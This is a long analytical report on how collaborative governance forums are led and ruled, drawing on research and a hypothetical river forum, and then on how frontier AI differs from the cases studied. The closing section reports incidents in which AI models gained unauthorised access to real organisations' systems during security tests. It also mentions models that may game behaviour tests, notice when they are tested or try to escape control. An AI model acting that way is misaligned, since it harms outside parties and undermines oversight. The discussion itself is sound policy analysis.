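Forums struggle when the parties hold different worldviews or when power is very unequal. Suppose a tribe believes a river should run free and a utility wants to dam it. More meetings may wear down the side with less money, or produce a plan that avoids mentioning the dam. A lawsuit or a public campaign can do more good here, because a court or a legislature can decide a question that the forum can only postpone. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Conflicts might be better than watered down collaborations* (2019) makes a similar case based on seven studies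 of water governance. The researchers see conflict and collaboration as closely linked, and expect conflict on the way to good governance.

Few studies cover deep conflicts or follow them for long, so the evidence doesn't show how often a fight leads to a better result. Open conflict is also expensive, and it can destroy whatever trust the parties had. But it can come before collaboration as well as after collaboration fails. In the Nevada tortoise dispute, opponents of the listing bargained successfully only after they went to court and lost.

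## Leadership and the choice of convenor

Whether an argument eases tensions or breaks up a forum depends partly on the chair. If the farmers and the utility's engineer start shouting, a chair who cuts them off too early may leave the real dispute unaddressed, while one who lets them go on may cause both sides to leave. Ansell and Gash recommend facilitative leadership, which guides the talks without dictating the result.

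In practice, this means keeping to the ground rules, drawing quiet members into the discussion and looking for bargains that leave both sides better off. The work takes time, money and skill, and several people can share it. Crosby and Bryson, who study leadership across sectors, distinguish a champion, who moves the process along day by day, from a sponsor, who stays in the background but gives the process authority and resources. In the river forum, the champion might be a county planner and the sponsor the elected head of the county.

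### Facilitation, mediation and arbitration

Parties sometimes negotiate well without help. For those who don't, Susskind and Cruikshank describe three levels of assistance, each more intrusive than the last.

1. Facilitation. The facilitator looks after the procedure. She makes sure the anglers get to speak and the engineer doesn't interrupt, but she offers no opinion on phosphorus.
2. Mediation. If the parties keep missing deals that would benefit both, a mediator gets involved in the substance. Suppose the utility would have to spend $4 million on a filter, while grass strips would keep the same amount of phosphorus out of the river and cost the farmers $1 million in lost land. The mediator might suggest that the utility pay the farmers $2 million to plant the strips. The farmers would gain $1 million and the utility would save $2 million.
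3. Non-binding arbitration. If mediation fails too, the third party writes a solution herself. The parties can still reject it, but they now have a complete proposal to argue about.

The more the outsider shapes the result, the more the parties care who she is.

### An outside broker or a leader from within

Ansell and Gash's fifth proposition covers forums with high conflict and low trust, but with fairly equal power and good reasons to take part. Such a forum can succeed with an honest broker whom all the parties accept, perhaps a professional mediator. The parties already want a deal and can defend their own interests, but they lack someone they all trust. A broker can earn more trust by staying neutral and keeping the procedure open.

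The sixth proposition is that when power is more unequal, or incentives to participate are weak or lopsided, collaboration is more likely to succeed with a strong "organic" leader, someone from among the parties whom they respect and trust from the outset. A hired mediator has little influence over a utility that is thinking of leaving, whereas a retired farmer who once sat on the utility's board and fishes the river at weekends can phone its director and ask him to stay.

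A county can hire a mediator but not an organic leader, whose standing depends on their history with the stakeholders. Ansell and Gash accept that the supply of such leaders depends on local circumstances, and that a lack of leadership may seriously limit what collaboration can achieve. Where power is unequal, their sixth proposition calls for a leader whom everyone already trusts, but a community that is also bitterly divided is unlikely to have one.

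### Can a leader be neutral and still help the weak?

The anglers can't check the utility's model of the river. If the leader spends part of the budget on a hydrologist for them, the utility may decide that she has taken sides. If she doesn't, the anglers may have a seat but no influence. Ansell and Gash recognise this conflict between helping weaker members and appearing neutral. They also recognise a similar one between neutrality and persuasion, since a mediator with no stake in the result may have little influence over the parties. A convenor can probably soften the first conflict by getting all the members, including the utility, to agree to the help in the ground rules at the start, for example as a fund for any member without technical staff.

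Another solution is to divide the work between a convenor with the standing to bring people in and facilitators with no obvious stake in the result. In a health reform effort in Georgia, a Republican member of the state's House of Representatives, who was also a respected lawyer, convened the working group. He invited legislators from other parties and stayed neutral about the result. Law professors at Georgia State University ran the discussions, although they had no training in facilitation. They gave everyone the same information and the same chance to comment on revisions, which reassured members that nobody was making deals between meetings.

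The government's choice of community officer for the Wombat Forest in Australia went badly. It appointed a former president of a local forest society who knew the forest well and had campaigned for years for sustainable logging. Logging was the main dispute, so some participants opposed him from the start. People later described screaming matches and members in tears, and neither the chairperson nor the government department made much effort to intervene.

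Ansell and Gash (2012) suggest in *Stewards, Mediators, and Catalysts* that a neutral professional might have made more progress there, but that even a very skilful mediator might have failed because the department was already in conflict with some residents.

### Stewards, mediators and catalysts

The 2012 paper divides facilitative leadership into three roles. One person may play all three, and which matters most depends on the situation.

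| Role | What the leader does | When it matters most | Who is better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steward | Calls the forum together and protects its integrity | Early on, and when conflict is high and trust low | An insider to bring people in, a professional to set ground rules |
| Mediator | Settles disputes, translates between parties and builds trust | When conflict is high and trust low | A professional to appear neutral, an insider to get a stalled process moving |
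| Catalyst | Spots opportunities and persuades the parties to pursue them | When the aim is to solve a problem creatively | An insider who knows the subject |

The examples come from the job-training boards that the Workforce Investment Act required. Acting as a steward, the leader of a large urban board let a smaller neighbouring county administer shared funds so that others would see that county as a leader. Acting as a catalyst, another leader commissioned a report on the economic value of adult literacy. People who had dismissed literacy as a social service became interested once they saw the benefit stated in millions of dollars.

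Ansell and Gash interviewed only ten workforce leaders, whom they found through people involved in a project on workforce leadership. The leaders were describing their own work, and many saw themselves as innovators. The interviews help show what the roles look like, but they can't show that a forum does better when its leader plays the right one.

### Three ways to run a forum

A forum also needs somebody to book the laboratory, apply for grants and answer letters. Provan and Kenis, in *Modes of Network Governance*, distinguish three ways a group of independent organisations can handle this work. The members can share it, with no separate office. One member can lead, as a hospital might in a network of local clinics. Or a separate body can do nothing but run the network, either as a single coordinator or as an office with staff and a board on which members sit.

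Four factors decide which form is likely to work.

| Factor | Shared by the members | Led by one member | Run by a separate body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Widespread | Thin among members, centred on the leader | Moderately widespread |
| Number of members | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Agreement on goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
| Need for coordination and joint skills | Low | Moderate | High |

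A lead member can manage with little trust among the others because each of them deals mainly with the leader. A separate body needs more trust among members because they have to supervise its staff together. The number of members also matters because the possible relationships multiply, from 15 pairs among six members to 190 among 20. Provan and Kenis think sharing leadership works best with fewer than six to eight members.

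In its first year, the river forum had five members: the farmers' association, the sewage utility, the anglers' club, the state water agency and the county.

- Trust: the farmers and the utility distrust each other, but everyone gets on with the county. This favours the county as leader.
- Number of members: five is few enough to share the work.
- Agreement on goals: they all want the fish to live, but they disagree about how far to cut phosphorus and who should pay. This favours a lead member.
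- Need for coordination: somebody has to organise a year of joint sampling, which is a moderate task and again favours a lead member.

Three of the four factors favor the county as leader. Provan and Kenis expect a form of governance to work less well the more factors it fails to match and the worse the mismatch. They don't say how to weigh one factor against another, but the mismatch on number of members matters little here, because a county that can lead ten members can also lead five.

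Ten years later the forum has 24 members in three counties. Most have worked together and agreed on a phosphorus target. The members now run a permanent monitoring programme and compete for federal grants. All four factors favour a separate body. The original county would also find it awkward to lead its neighbours.

Each form has a typical weakness. Where members share the work, a few may end up doing most of it and burn out. A lead member is efficient, but it may put its own needs first, and the others may lose interest. A separate body is more balanced, though members may come to find it bureaucratic. Governments and AI companies face a similar choice when they decide who should convene joint tests of AI models.

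Researchers have hardly tested the theory as a whole. Van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, in *Modes of network governance revisited*, reviewed 184 empirical studies that cite it. Only six considered all four factors, and the reviewers, who include one of the theory's originators, call the evidence on the factors "small and primarily anecdotal". Among the 47 studies that looked at effectiveness, good results were more often associated with a lead member or a separate body than with shared governance. The form may not have caused those results, since better-funded networks may be more able to pay for an office. The four factors are a sensible checklist for a convenor, but they are not a proven rule.

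### What the Case Databank studies found

Most research on collaboration uses either a few detailed cases or a large survey. *Understanding Collaboration* (Douglas, Ansell and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Collaborative Governance Case Databank as a middle way between the two. Researchers who have studied a forum fill in a standard report on it, with written descriptions and scores from 1 to 5. The reports are open to anyone. According to the Collaborative Governance Case Database website, a journal reviewer once looked up the raw data behind a study and debated the interpretation with its authors.

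*Pathways to collaborative performance* (Douglas, Berthod and colleagues, 2020) uses 26 local cases to examine which combinations of conditions go with success. The conditions were strong incentives (including interdependence and fairly equal resources), clear rules, effective leadership and an intensive process with plenty of direct contact. A forum counted as performing well if at least two of these were true: it achieved most of its goals, it kept the support of most parties, and it had the backing and capacity to continue.

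No single condition proved necessary for success. To count as necessary, a condition had to score at least 0.9 on a measure of how consistently it was present when forums performed well, where 1 means always. Leadership scored 0.798 and incentives 0.799. Two combinations were reliably linked to success. Six cases had strong incentives, leadership and an intensive process. Another three had strong incentives and clear rules without an intensive process, so strong leadership was not essential there.

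The published scores also allow a simple count. "Strong" here means a case met at least two of the three criteria for that condition.

| | Strong leadership | Weak leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives | 6 of 7 performed well | 4 of 6 performed well |
| Weak incentives | 3 of 8 performed well | 1 of 5 performed well |

Incentives made a bigger difference than leadership. Of the 13 forums with strong incentives, 10 performed well, compared with 4 of the 13 with weak incentives. Of the 15 forums with strong leadership, 9 performed well, compared with 5 of the 11 with weak leadership. Ansell and Gash expect leadership to matter most where incentives are weak, but the performance gap between forums with strong and weak leadership was about the same whether incentives were strong or weak. With so few cases, rescoring one or two forums could change that.

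When Douglas and colleagues relaxed their threshold, they found one case, Milan's Area C congestion charge zone, in which strong leadership seemed to be enough without the other conditions. The city launched the zone with only basic rules and adjusted them in response to requests and complaints from residents and other affected groups.

In *Taming the snake in paradise*, Torfing, Cristofoli and colleagues (2020) looked at a narrower kind of success, whether a forum produced innovative solutions. They compared 32 cases on four leadership roles (convenor, steward, mediator and catalyst) and two features of the rules, clarity and openness. Again no single condition was necessary, but effective stewards and catalysts appeared in every combination linked to innovation. When leaders filled all four roles well, the rules made no difference. Where the rules were clear, a forum could innovate without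 an effective convenor if the other three roles were filled well. Torfing and colleagues conclude that active leadership matters more for innovation than rules do.

One of their cases is a committee in Gentofte, Denmark, which brought ten young people and five politicians together to write a youth policy. Council staff with experience as facilitators settled disputes and made sure everyone got a hearing. They also invited outside speakers and organised "innovation camps" to get members away from routine thinking.

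The finding about catalysts is weaker than it looks. Researchers use the report form to rate how effective the leaders were at creating opportunities for creative problem-solving and how far the forum created innovative solutions. The same researcher normally rates both, so a forum that produced something new would probably score highly on both. The 32 cases also offer little contrast. Twelve had all four roles and both features of the rules, and only 13 of the 64 possible combinations occurred.

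### Leadership on its own

Very little quantitative evidence isolates the effect of leadership. Scott's watershed study recorded only whether a group had a coordinator, a rough stand-in for good leadership. The studies of network management that George and colleagues combined cover much more than the choice of leader.

The effect of leadership is hard to isolate, partly because leaders are involved in everything a forum does. If the farmers come to trust the utility, the credit might belong to the chair, to the year of joint sampling or to the court ruling that brought them together. Ansell and Gash warn that people tend to attribute too much to leaders because they are the most visible part of a forum and take responsibility for its results. Able leaders may also choose forums that already have good prospects. One workforce leader Ansell and Gash interviewed advised others not to collaborate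 when it isn't working. A leader who follows that advice will have a better record than an equally skilled one who takes on every dispute.

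## The rules of the forum: membership, consensus, openness and deadlines

Members will want to know beforehand who belongs, how a plan passes and when the talks end, because they may not yet trust the chair to settle such questions as they come up, and even an able chair may leave. Ansell and Gash consider these ground rules critical to whether people see the process as legitimate. Members often arrive sceptical, and clear rules that apply to everyone reassure them that they will get a fair hearing. When Ontario tried and failed to make training policy collaboratively, it was unclear whether officials were there to direct the others, to explain which results the government would accept, or to lead the planning themselves.

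### Who belongs

The usual advice is to include everyone the issue affects, even troublesome parties. People who had no chance to take part rarely feel committed to the result. In a forum on coal that Barbara Gray studied, an attempt to exclude some parties threatened the legitimacy of the whole process.

But wide membership has drawbacks. Ansell and colleagues cite earlier findings that large groups are unwieldy, that more members can block a decision, and that some members leave the work to others. Suppose the river forum grows from five members to 24. In a three-hour meeting, each member's share of the time falls from 36 minutes to seven and a half. If each member independently has a 95% chance of accepting a given plan, the chance that all accept it falls from 77% to 29%.

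Convenors therefore often practise "selective activation", inviting the parties whose skills, resources or consent the task requires and leaving others out, at least for a while. Ansell and colleagues tested whether a forum's purpose helps explain how inclusive it is. Of their 39 cases, 21 had complete enough data, and 13 of those counted as inclusive. Nine of the 13 had a purpose that seemed to call for wide membership, such as gaining public support or containing a conflict. The other four had narrower purposes and little trust at the start, but their members worked on aligning their interests and solving problems together.

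This is weak evidence for selective activation. The researchers inferred the convenor's strategy from the forum's purpose, and they call their sorting of purposes relatively crude. For instance, they counted innovation as a reason for narrow membership, though they concede that a more varied group might be more creative. They did not test whether inclusive forums got better results.

Two cases show different approaches to membership. In Victoria, Australia, a committee on family violence admitted only the umbrella bodies of the non-governmental organisations in the field. This caused some difficulty but made the committee more efficient, and its membership stayed stable. The Blackfoot Challenge in the United States began with a rancher and an environmental regulator who distrusted each other, and grew to more than 20 people over a decade.

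Starting small and adding members gradually looks like a sensible compromise, and a simulation that Ansell and colleagues cite supports it. But the founders may settle the main questions before others join, as the farm districts in California's groundwater agencies could. A forum could let newcomers reopen any decision that directly affects them, which would slow the forum down but give the founders a reason to consult future members early.

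### Unanimity, fallback votes and majorities

Suppose that, of the river forum's first five members, the utility would accept a phosphorus cut of at most 10%, the farmers 15%, the county 30%, the state water agency 40% and the anglers 60%. For now, assume that all five prefer a small cut to none.

| Rule | Largest cut that can pass | Who can block a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 10% | Any one member |
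| Consensus, with a fallback vote of four in five | 15% | Any two members |
| Simple majority | 30% | Any three members |

The first row shows the "lowest common denominator" problem, in which a unanimous plan can go no further than its most reluctant member will accept. Unanimity can also produce deadlock. If the anglers would rather have no plan than a cut below 20%, no figure is acceptable to both them and the utility. The fallback vote would break that deadlock, but it would let the other four pass a 10% cut over the anglers' objections.

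The table leaves out side deals, which are the best argument for consensus. If the others can't outvote a member, they have to persuade or compensate it, which gives them a reason to find out what it needs. A bargain like the one between the utility and the farmers over grass strips could let both accept a much larger cut. In Richard Margerum's survey of collaborative groups, consensus seemed to bring out individual viewpoints and encourage cooperation. A utility that agreed to the plan is also less likely to fight it in court than one that lost a vote.

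A fallback vote affects the talks even if nobody calls it. The utility knows that the others can pass 15% without it, so it may offer 12% in return for more time. But the others may also stop trying to persuade the utility and wait for the vote. Waiting would be harder if the rules allowed the vote only after a set period and after the forum had answered the objections in writing.

Many technical committees use a looser idea of consensus. The American National Standards Institute defines it as "more than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity", and requires an effort to resolve every objection. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, works by "rough consensus". The chair of a working group judges whether one view clearly dominates, and a steering group then checks that judgement after inviting comments from the whole organisation.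 No single member has a veto, but the outcome depends heavily on the chair's judgement.

### What commercial stakes did to the IETF

Most of the IETF's early members were academic and government researchers. About half of its participants came from the private sector in 1993, and more than 80% did by 2001. By then a standard could determine which companies had to change their products. One working group on instant messaging received proposals from both Microsoft and AOL, which were competing for that market.

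In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010, published in the American Economic Review in 2012), Simcoe measured how this shift affected the time to agreement. For each working group, Simcoe calculated the "suit-to-beard ratio", the share of organisations on its mailing list that had commercial addresses. Commercially important groups might also have harder technical work, which would also slow agreement. To account for this, Simcoe compared standards with a second kind of IETF document, which goes through the same process, often in the same group, but carries no official endorsement. A slow chair or a hard problem delays both kinds, but only an endorsed standard creates winners and losers.

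Among proposals first submitted between 1993 and 2003, endorsed standards took 774 days on average, while the other documents took 595. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of about 234 days.

The estimate falls to 5.4 days when Simcoe compares only documents from the same group, and rises to 12.3 days when the analysis accounts for contested proposals that switch to the unendorsed track. The effect was largest for the parts of the system closest to users' applications, where firms were innovating fastest. Proposals with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer still. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer in a compromise because they worked on only one or two standards and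 couldn't trade a concession in one for support in another.

The study doesn't compare the IETF with a body that votes, so it can't show how much of the delay the consensus rule caused. It also doesn't show that the delay was wasteful, because some of the extra time may have produced better standards.

Simcoe's theoretical model helps explain why the firms don't just settle. Suppose two firms have equally good designs, and the one whose design becomes the standard earns $100 million while the other earns $40 million. If they wait a year, each loses $10 million and has an even chance of winning, so waiting is worth $60 million to each (half of 100, plus half of 40, minus 10). The firm that is behind today will settle only if it gets at least another $20 million, perhaps through cheap patent licences. The winner could give up $20 million and still have $80 million, which is more than it would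 expect from waiting.

But a concession is often worth less to the firm that receives it than it costs the firm that makes it. If each dollar the winner gives up is worth only 40 cents to the loser, the winner has to give up $50 million. That leaves it with $50 million, so it prefers to wait. In the model, delay becomes excessive only when the members have rival interests and lack a cheap way to compensate one another. A forum can reduce the second problem by allowing deals that cover several issues at once.

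A forum can also appoint someone to break deadlocks. Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* models consensus without compensation as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. In the model, a neutral party with the power to break deadlocks can improve on this even without knowing anything about the quality of the proposals. This is a theoretical result, but it supports giving a convenor or an outside arbitrator the last word after a long stalemate.

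### What outsiders can see

Openness reassures members as well as the public. According to Ansell and Gash, it lets members feel confident that the negotiation is real and not a cover for private deals. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and its public archives include the email debates. Simcoe was able to reconstruct a decade of disputes from those archives, and a small firm that suspected a larger one of steering a committee could do the same.

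The argument for confidentiality is that people speak more freely when their words won't be used against them. Suppose the farmers' leader would accept a ten-metre strip of grass along each stream if the utility paid for the land. If she says so in an open meeting, her members may read about the concession before she has got anything in return. She will probably repeat her opening position in public and bargain in private. Full openness can then hurt the anglers, who are less likely to be included in the private talks. Confidentiality also helps people admit mistakes, as pilots do when NASA removes their names from safety reports.

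A forum can combine the two by applying different rules to different kinds of information:

- Membership, funding, agendas, draft plans, votes and the reasons for the final decision are public.
- Members can make tentative offers in private sessions. The published notes list the options they discussed without saying who proposed each one.
- An outside body, such as a university laboratory, holds the farms' fertiliser records and publishes only totals for each stretch of river. It withholds the total for any stretch with fewer than five farms, since readers could guess whose records lay behind it.
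- Any deal struck in private has to come back to an open meeting before it counts.

The last rule matters most to people without a seat on the forum, because it lets them object before an agreement takes effect. These rules are based on reasoning about incentives and on examples such as NASA's. Comparing similar forums that met in public and in private would provide stronger evidence.

### Deadlines

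Without an end date, meetings can continue indefinitely, and some members may want them to. Suppose the utility expects to have to buy a $4 million filter and could earn 5% a year on the money until then. Each year of delay then earns it $200,000. If sending an engineer to the meetings costs $50,000 a year, the utility gains $150,000 a year by attending, asking for further studies and never agreeing.

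Ansell and Gash report two objections to deadlines, both from the legal scholar Jody Freeman. A deadline may arbitrarily limit what the parties discuss, and it may weaken their incentive to cooperate over the long term, because it suggests that the relationship will end when the plan is done. Other writers they cite accept timetables as long as they are realistic. If a forum needs a year of river samples but has to finish in nine months, its members will argue from whatever figures they brought.

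The consequence of missing a deadline matters more than the date. If the river stays as it is when the deadline passes, the deadline helps the utility, which only has to wait. The utility has a reason to settle if the state will then set its own limits. A deadline without a consequence may achieve little, as the late arrival of European AI standards suggests.

The IETF has a milder rule, under which a draft expires after six months unless its authors revise it. This clears away abandoned proposals without cutting off active ones, but it doesn't stop long disputes, since the authors can keep revising. A forum meant to last could set firm dates for particular tasks, such as the first joint samples, and a review date for itself instead of an end date.

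### Monitoring and graduated penalties

Once members have agreed, they need rules for checking that everybody keeps the agreement. The best-known work on this is by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that manage a shared forest, fishery or irrigation system. Some of these communities had managed their resource for a long time, though many scholars had assumed that users would take too much without government control or private ownership. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight design principles that the long-lasting arrangements seemed to share.

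Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies that had tested the principles directly or indirectly. They drew 77 cases from the more detailed studies and recorded whether each community had managed its resource successfully and which principles it followed. They split three of the principles in two, giving 11 conditions. The number of cases differs between conditions because many case studies did not mention all 11.

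| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Somebody monitors users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
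| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated penalties | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government respects users' right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Smaller bodies nested within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The strongest result concerns whom the monitors answer to. Two forests in Nepal show why this might matter. In one, households paid and supervised the guards. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, users had no such control, and people were starting to take too much wood.

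Graduated penalties start small and grow with the seriousness or number of offences. A farmer who ploughs up her grass strip might get a warning the first time, pay a $500 fine the second and lose her share of a grant the third. A light first penalty keeps people who made an honest mistake inside the community, and members are more willing to impose it than to expel a neighbour. The penalties also have to be enforced. Three communities in Maharashtra, India, all had graduated penalties on paper, but only the one that strictly applied them managed its forest well.

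These counts probably overstate the effect of each condition. A researcher explaining why a fishery collapsed will look for what was missing, while one describing a thriving fishery may never mention a missing rule. The state of a resource can also affect which rules people adopt. Among 95 Indian forest systems, those with guards had worse forests, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forests were in trouble. Some critics also argue that a close community can do without penalties. In one Zimbabwean district, people preferred to spend their time negotiating agreement over water.

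In Ostrom's communities, unlike most collaborative forums, members are harmed when others break the rules. Fishers who let a neighbour overfish lose some of their own catch, so a monitor who answers to them has good reason to be strict. Polluters gain little from catching one another, because the harm falls largely on other people. This may be one reason Responsible Care's move to outside certification had no measurable effect. In the river forum, the monitor should answer to the anglers as well as the farmers and the utility. Cox and colleagues did not analyse systems larger than communities, though they think it plausible that several of Ostrom's principles would apply there. *Governing the Anti-commons* (Simcoe, 2013) has since adapted her framework to standards bodies.

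### How partners hold one another to account

Monitoring is simplest when everybody has made the same commitment, but members of a collaborative forum usually commit to different things and already answer to someone else. In 2006 the Dutch public prosecution service began working with police, local authorities and hotels to detect human trafficking. The police were used to counting arrests and convictions, while the hotels cared about customers and their reputation. The partners had no shared measure of success and no clear lines of authority.

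*Performance Management in Collaborative Governance* (Waardenburg, Groenleer and de Jong, 2025) reviews 104 studies of this problem. The review finds that partners are often unsure who answers to whom and for what. Some resist being judged on results they can't fully control. Others do the minimum and claim credit for what the whole group achieved.

One answer is to measure individual promises and the shared result separately. The river forum could publish the metres of grass each farmer has planted and the date when the utility's filter starts working, alongside the phosphorus in the river. The planting and filter records show who has kept their promises, while the phosphorus level shows whether those promises were worth making. A wet spring can change the phosphorus level, though, so it would be unfair to blame anyone for one bad year. In practice, collaborations mostly measure effort.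 One study in the review found that 78% of collaborations' measures covered inputs and processes, and another found that only 11% covered outcomes.

Performance data is of little use unless the partners discuss it. Waardenburg and colleagues describe "performance summits", regular meetings at which partners go through the data, compare explanations and decide what to change. A study of 18 collaborations found that these meetings helped, mainly because the partners learned from them. The meetings can also be a mild penalty, since a farmer who planted no grass has to explain this to those who did.

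Only 18 of the 104 studies looked at whether managing performance in this way improves results, and all 18 reported that it did. This agreement is a reason for caution, since failed schemes, like failed forums, may rarely be written about. The review found no experiments, and its eight quantitative studies all relied on surveys.

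## How frontier AI differs from the cases studied

Members of the river forum can review last year's phosphorus figures together because anyone can sample the river and nobody's business depends on keeping the results secret. Frontier AI is harder to check, its developers are more secretive, and the technology changes much faster. Whether the findings from watersheds, chemicals and aviation still apply depends on which of the five conditions each difference affects, and whether it makes that condition easier or harder to meet.

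### Speed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on how dangerous its models are. The February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models carried very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, according to a review by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models up to 15 July. By then Anthropic had Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased system that was slightly more capable overall, so it had surpassed its own best model at least twice in about five months. Opus 5 came out later.

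The collaborations in the studies moved far more slowly.

| What happened | How long it took |
|---|---|
| Anthropic overtook its best model at least twice | About 5 months |
| The IETF agreed an average endorsed internet standard (1993–2003) | 2.1 years |
| A US agency finished an average negotiated rule | 2.8 years |
| A watershed group became old enough for Scott to expect an effect on its stream | 4 years |
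| The Sacramento Water Forum renegotiated its agreement | More than 5 years |
| The Blackfoot Challenge grew from two people who distrusted each other to more than 20 | A decade |

Only the last row of the table comes close to measuring trust, and one company's releases over one spring are a small sample. Still, at that pace, Anthropic would surpass its own best model about ten times in the time the IETF takes, on average, to agree on one standard.

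The speed of AI development makes trust harder to build. It also makes a forum's rules harder to keep current, since a test written for one model may reveal little about the next. Ansell and Gash advise against collaboration when an agency must act quickly. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) adds that the regimes for hazards such as nuclear accidents and pandemics were usually prompted by disasters and built trust over decades. AI governance would have to build the same trust before a disaster occurs.

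Trust may depend more on how many promises people have kept than on how much time has passed, though. Developers and officials who work together on every new model could complete several rounds of Ansell and Gash's cycle in a year. They can also agree on checks that don't depend on a particular release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed how four companies used AI agents internally during one month.

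### Rivalry between firms and countries

An AI company that holds back a model for extra tests may lose customers to a competitor within weeks, while a utility can spend two years in a river forum without losing customers to another utility. This risk makes an AI company's promises more costly to keep and gives it less reason to take part in collaborative governance.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an argument between Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin cited Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its revised safety policy, which dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the revision as necessary for flexibility, and listed safety measures that had cost the company money, such as strict filters on biological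 questions. He also argued that a company can raise the whole industry's standards far more effectively from the frontier. That may be true, but any competitor can use the same argument to justify staying in the race.

Rivalry between countries also weakens the threat of law, because a government may hesitate to impose costs on its own companies if it thinks foreign ones will escape them. Mengesha considers global coordination unrealistic for now and would start with schemes within single countries, between pairs of countries or among groups of companies, with procedures compatible enough to join up later.

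Chinese and Western organisations do sometimes work together. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), had contributors from Huawei and Alibaba Cloud as well as the British Standards Institution. But writing a report together is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up an advantage. The report's survey of 24 countries found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

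### Trade and state secrets

NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report and publish what went wrong. In frontier AI, the lesson itself may be sensitive. Explaining how a model got around a safeguard could help criminals, and describing how the company trained the model could help competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety.

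METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how competition between AI developers can limit what outsiders can check. METR had extensive access to private data for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers have to trust its judgement of the redacted evidence because they can't check it themselves.

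Governments also keep secrets. A government that learns a model can break into foreign computer systems has reasons not to tell anyone, even its allies. Mengesha suggests tiered access or delayed release for such information. These would help, but people in the lowest tier would still have less evidence to argue from than everyone else. Secrecy makes it harder to balance knowledge among participants and limits how open a forum can be.

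Developers also lose when less information is public. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that sharing details privately with competitors is very hard for them, socially and legally, so they mostly learn about each other's safety work from what is public.

### A public with no seat

California's rural households had no agency of their own, but the state knew where their wells were. Frontier AI could affect most of the world's people, who have no association to speak for them and want different things. For example, a patient who relies on a model for medical advice may want new versions released sooner than someone who has never used one.

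Some of those affected by frontier AI can't be identified until something goes wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic notified the affected organisations afterwards. No convenor could have invited these organisations beforehand, because nobody knew who they would be.

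This makes it harder to balance power, and giving civil society groups a few seats would not solve the problem, as MSI Integrity found with supply-chain schemes. Cotra suggests that outside scientists could partly fill the gap, since a catastrophe would harm them too and they would gain much less than company employees from faster AI development. But Cotra adds that they currently know too little about what happens inside the companies to contribute effectively to discussions of standards.

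### Harm that nobody can undo

The farmer who ploughs up her grass strip gets a warning because the grass will grow back. A warning is useless after a model has helped someone start a pandemic. Even a large fine is limited by what the company can pay. If an accident does $1 trillion of damage and the company can pay at most $50 billion, the other 95% falls on everybody else, so the company has too little reason to prevent the accident.

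Irreversible harm also rules out much of the trial and error through which forums improve. Mengesha argues that severe harm and short response times make learning by doing undesirable or infeasible. For consequences that are widespread and hard to reverse, Qiao and colleagues want dangerous-capability tests before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and a way to shut the system down. The rules of a forum for frontier AI therefore have to cover more from the start than those of the river forums did.

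The danger may not unite the parties, although nobody would escape a big enough catastrophe. In experiments on climate cooperation that Mengesha cites, players who did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay stopped investing enough to avoid it, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

Firms may not spend enough to prevent a shared disaster if they don't know how much is enough. Suppose five firms will each lose $100 million unless together they spend enough on safety. If they know that $50 million is enough and four of them have spent $10 million each, the fifth can avoid its loss by spending the last $10 million. Now suppose the amount needed could be anything up to $250 million, with every figure equally likely. Another $10 million from one firm cuts the chance of disaster by only four percentage points, which is worth $4 million to that firm and $20 million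 to all five. So no firm spends the money, even though each would avoid a $100 million loss if they all spent $50 million.

Emerson and colleagues list uncertainty among the drivers of collaboration. That seems right when the parties need to pool what they know, but uncertainty about where the danger begins can discourage collaboration.

### What METR could and couldn't verify

Two laboratories can both measure the phosphorus in a stream, but there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, according to Cotra, who works on such assessments. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested, as the UK government's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

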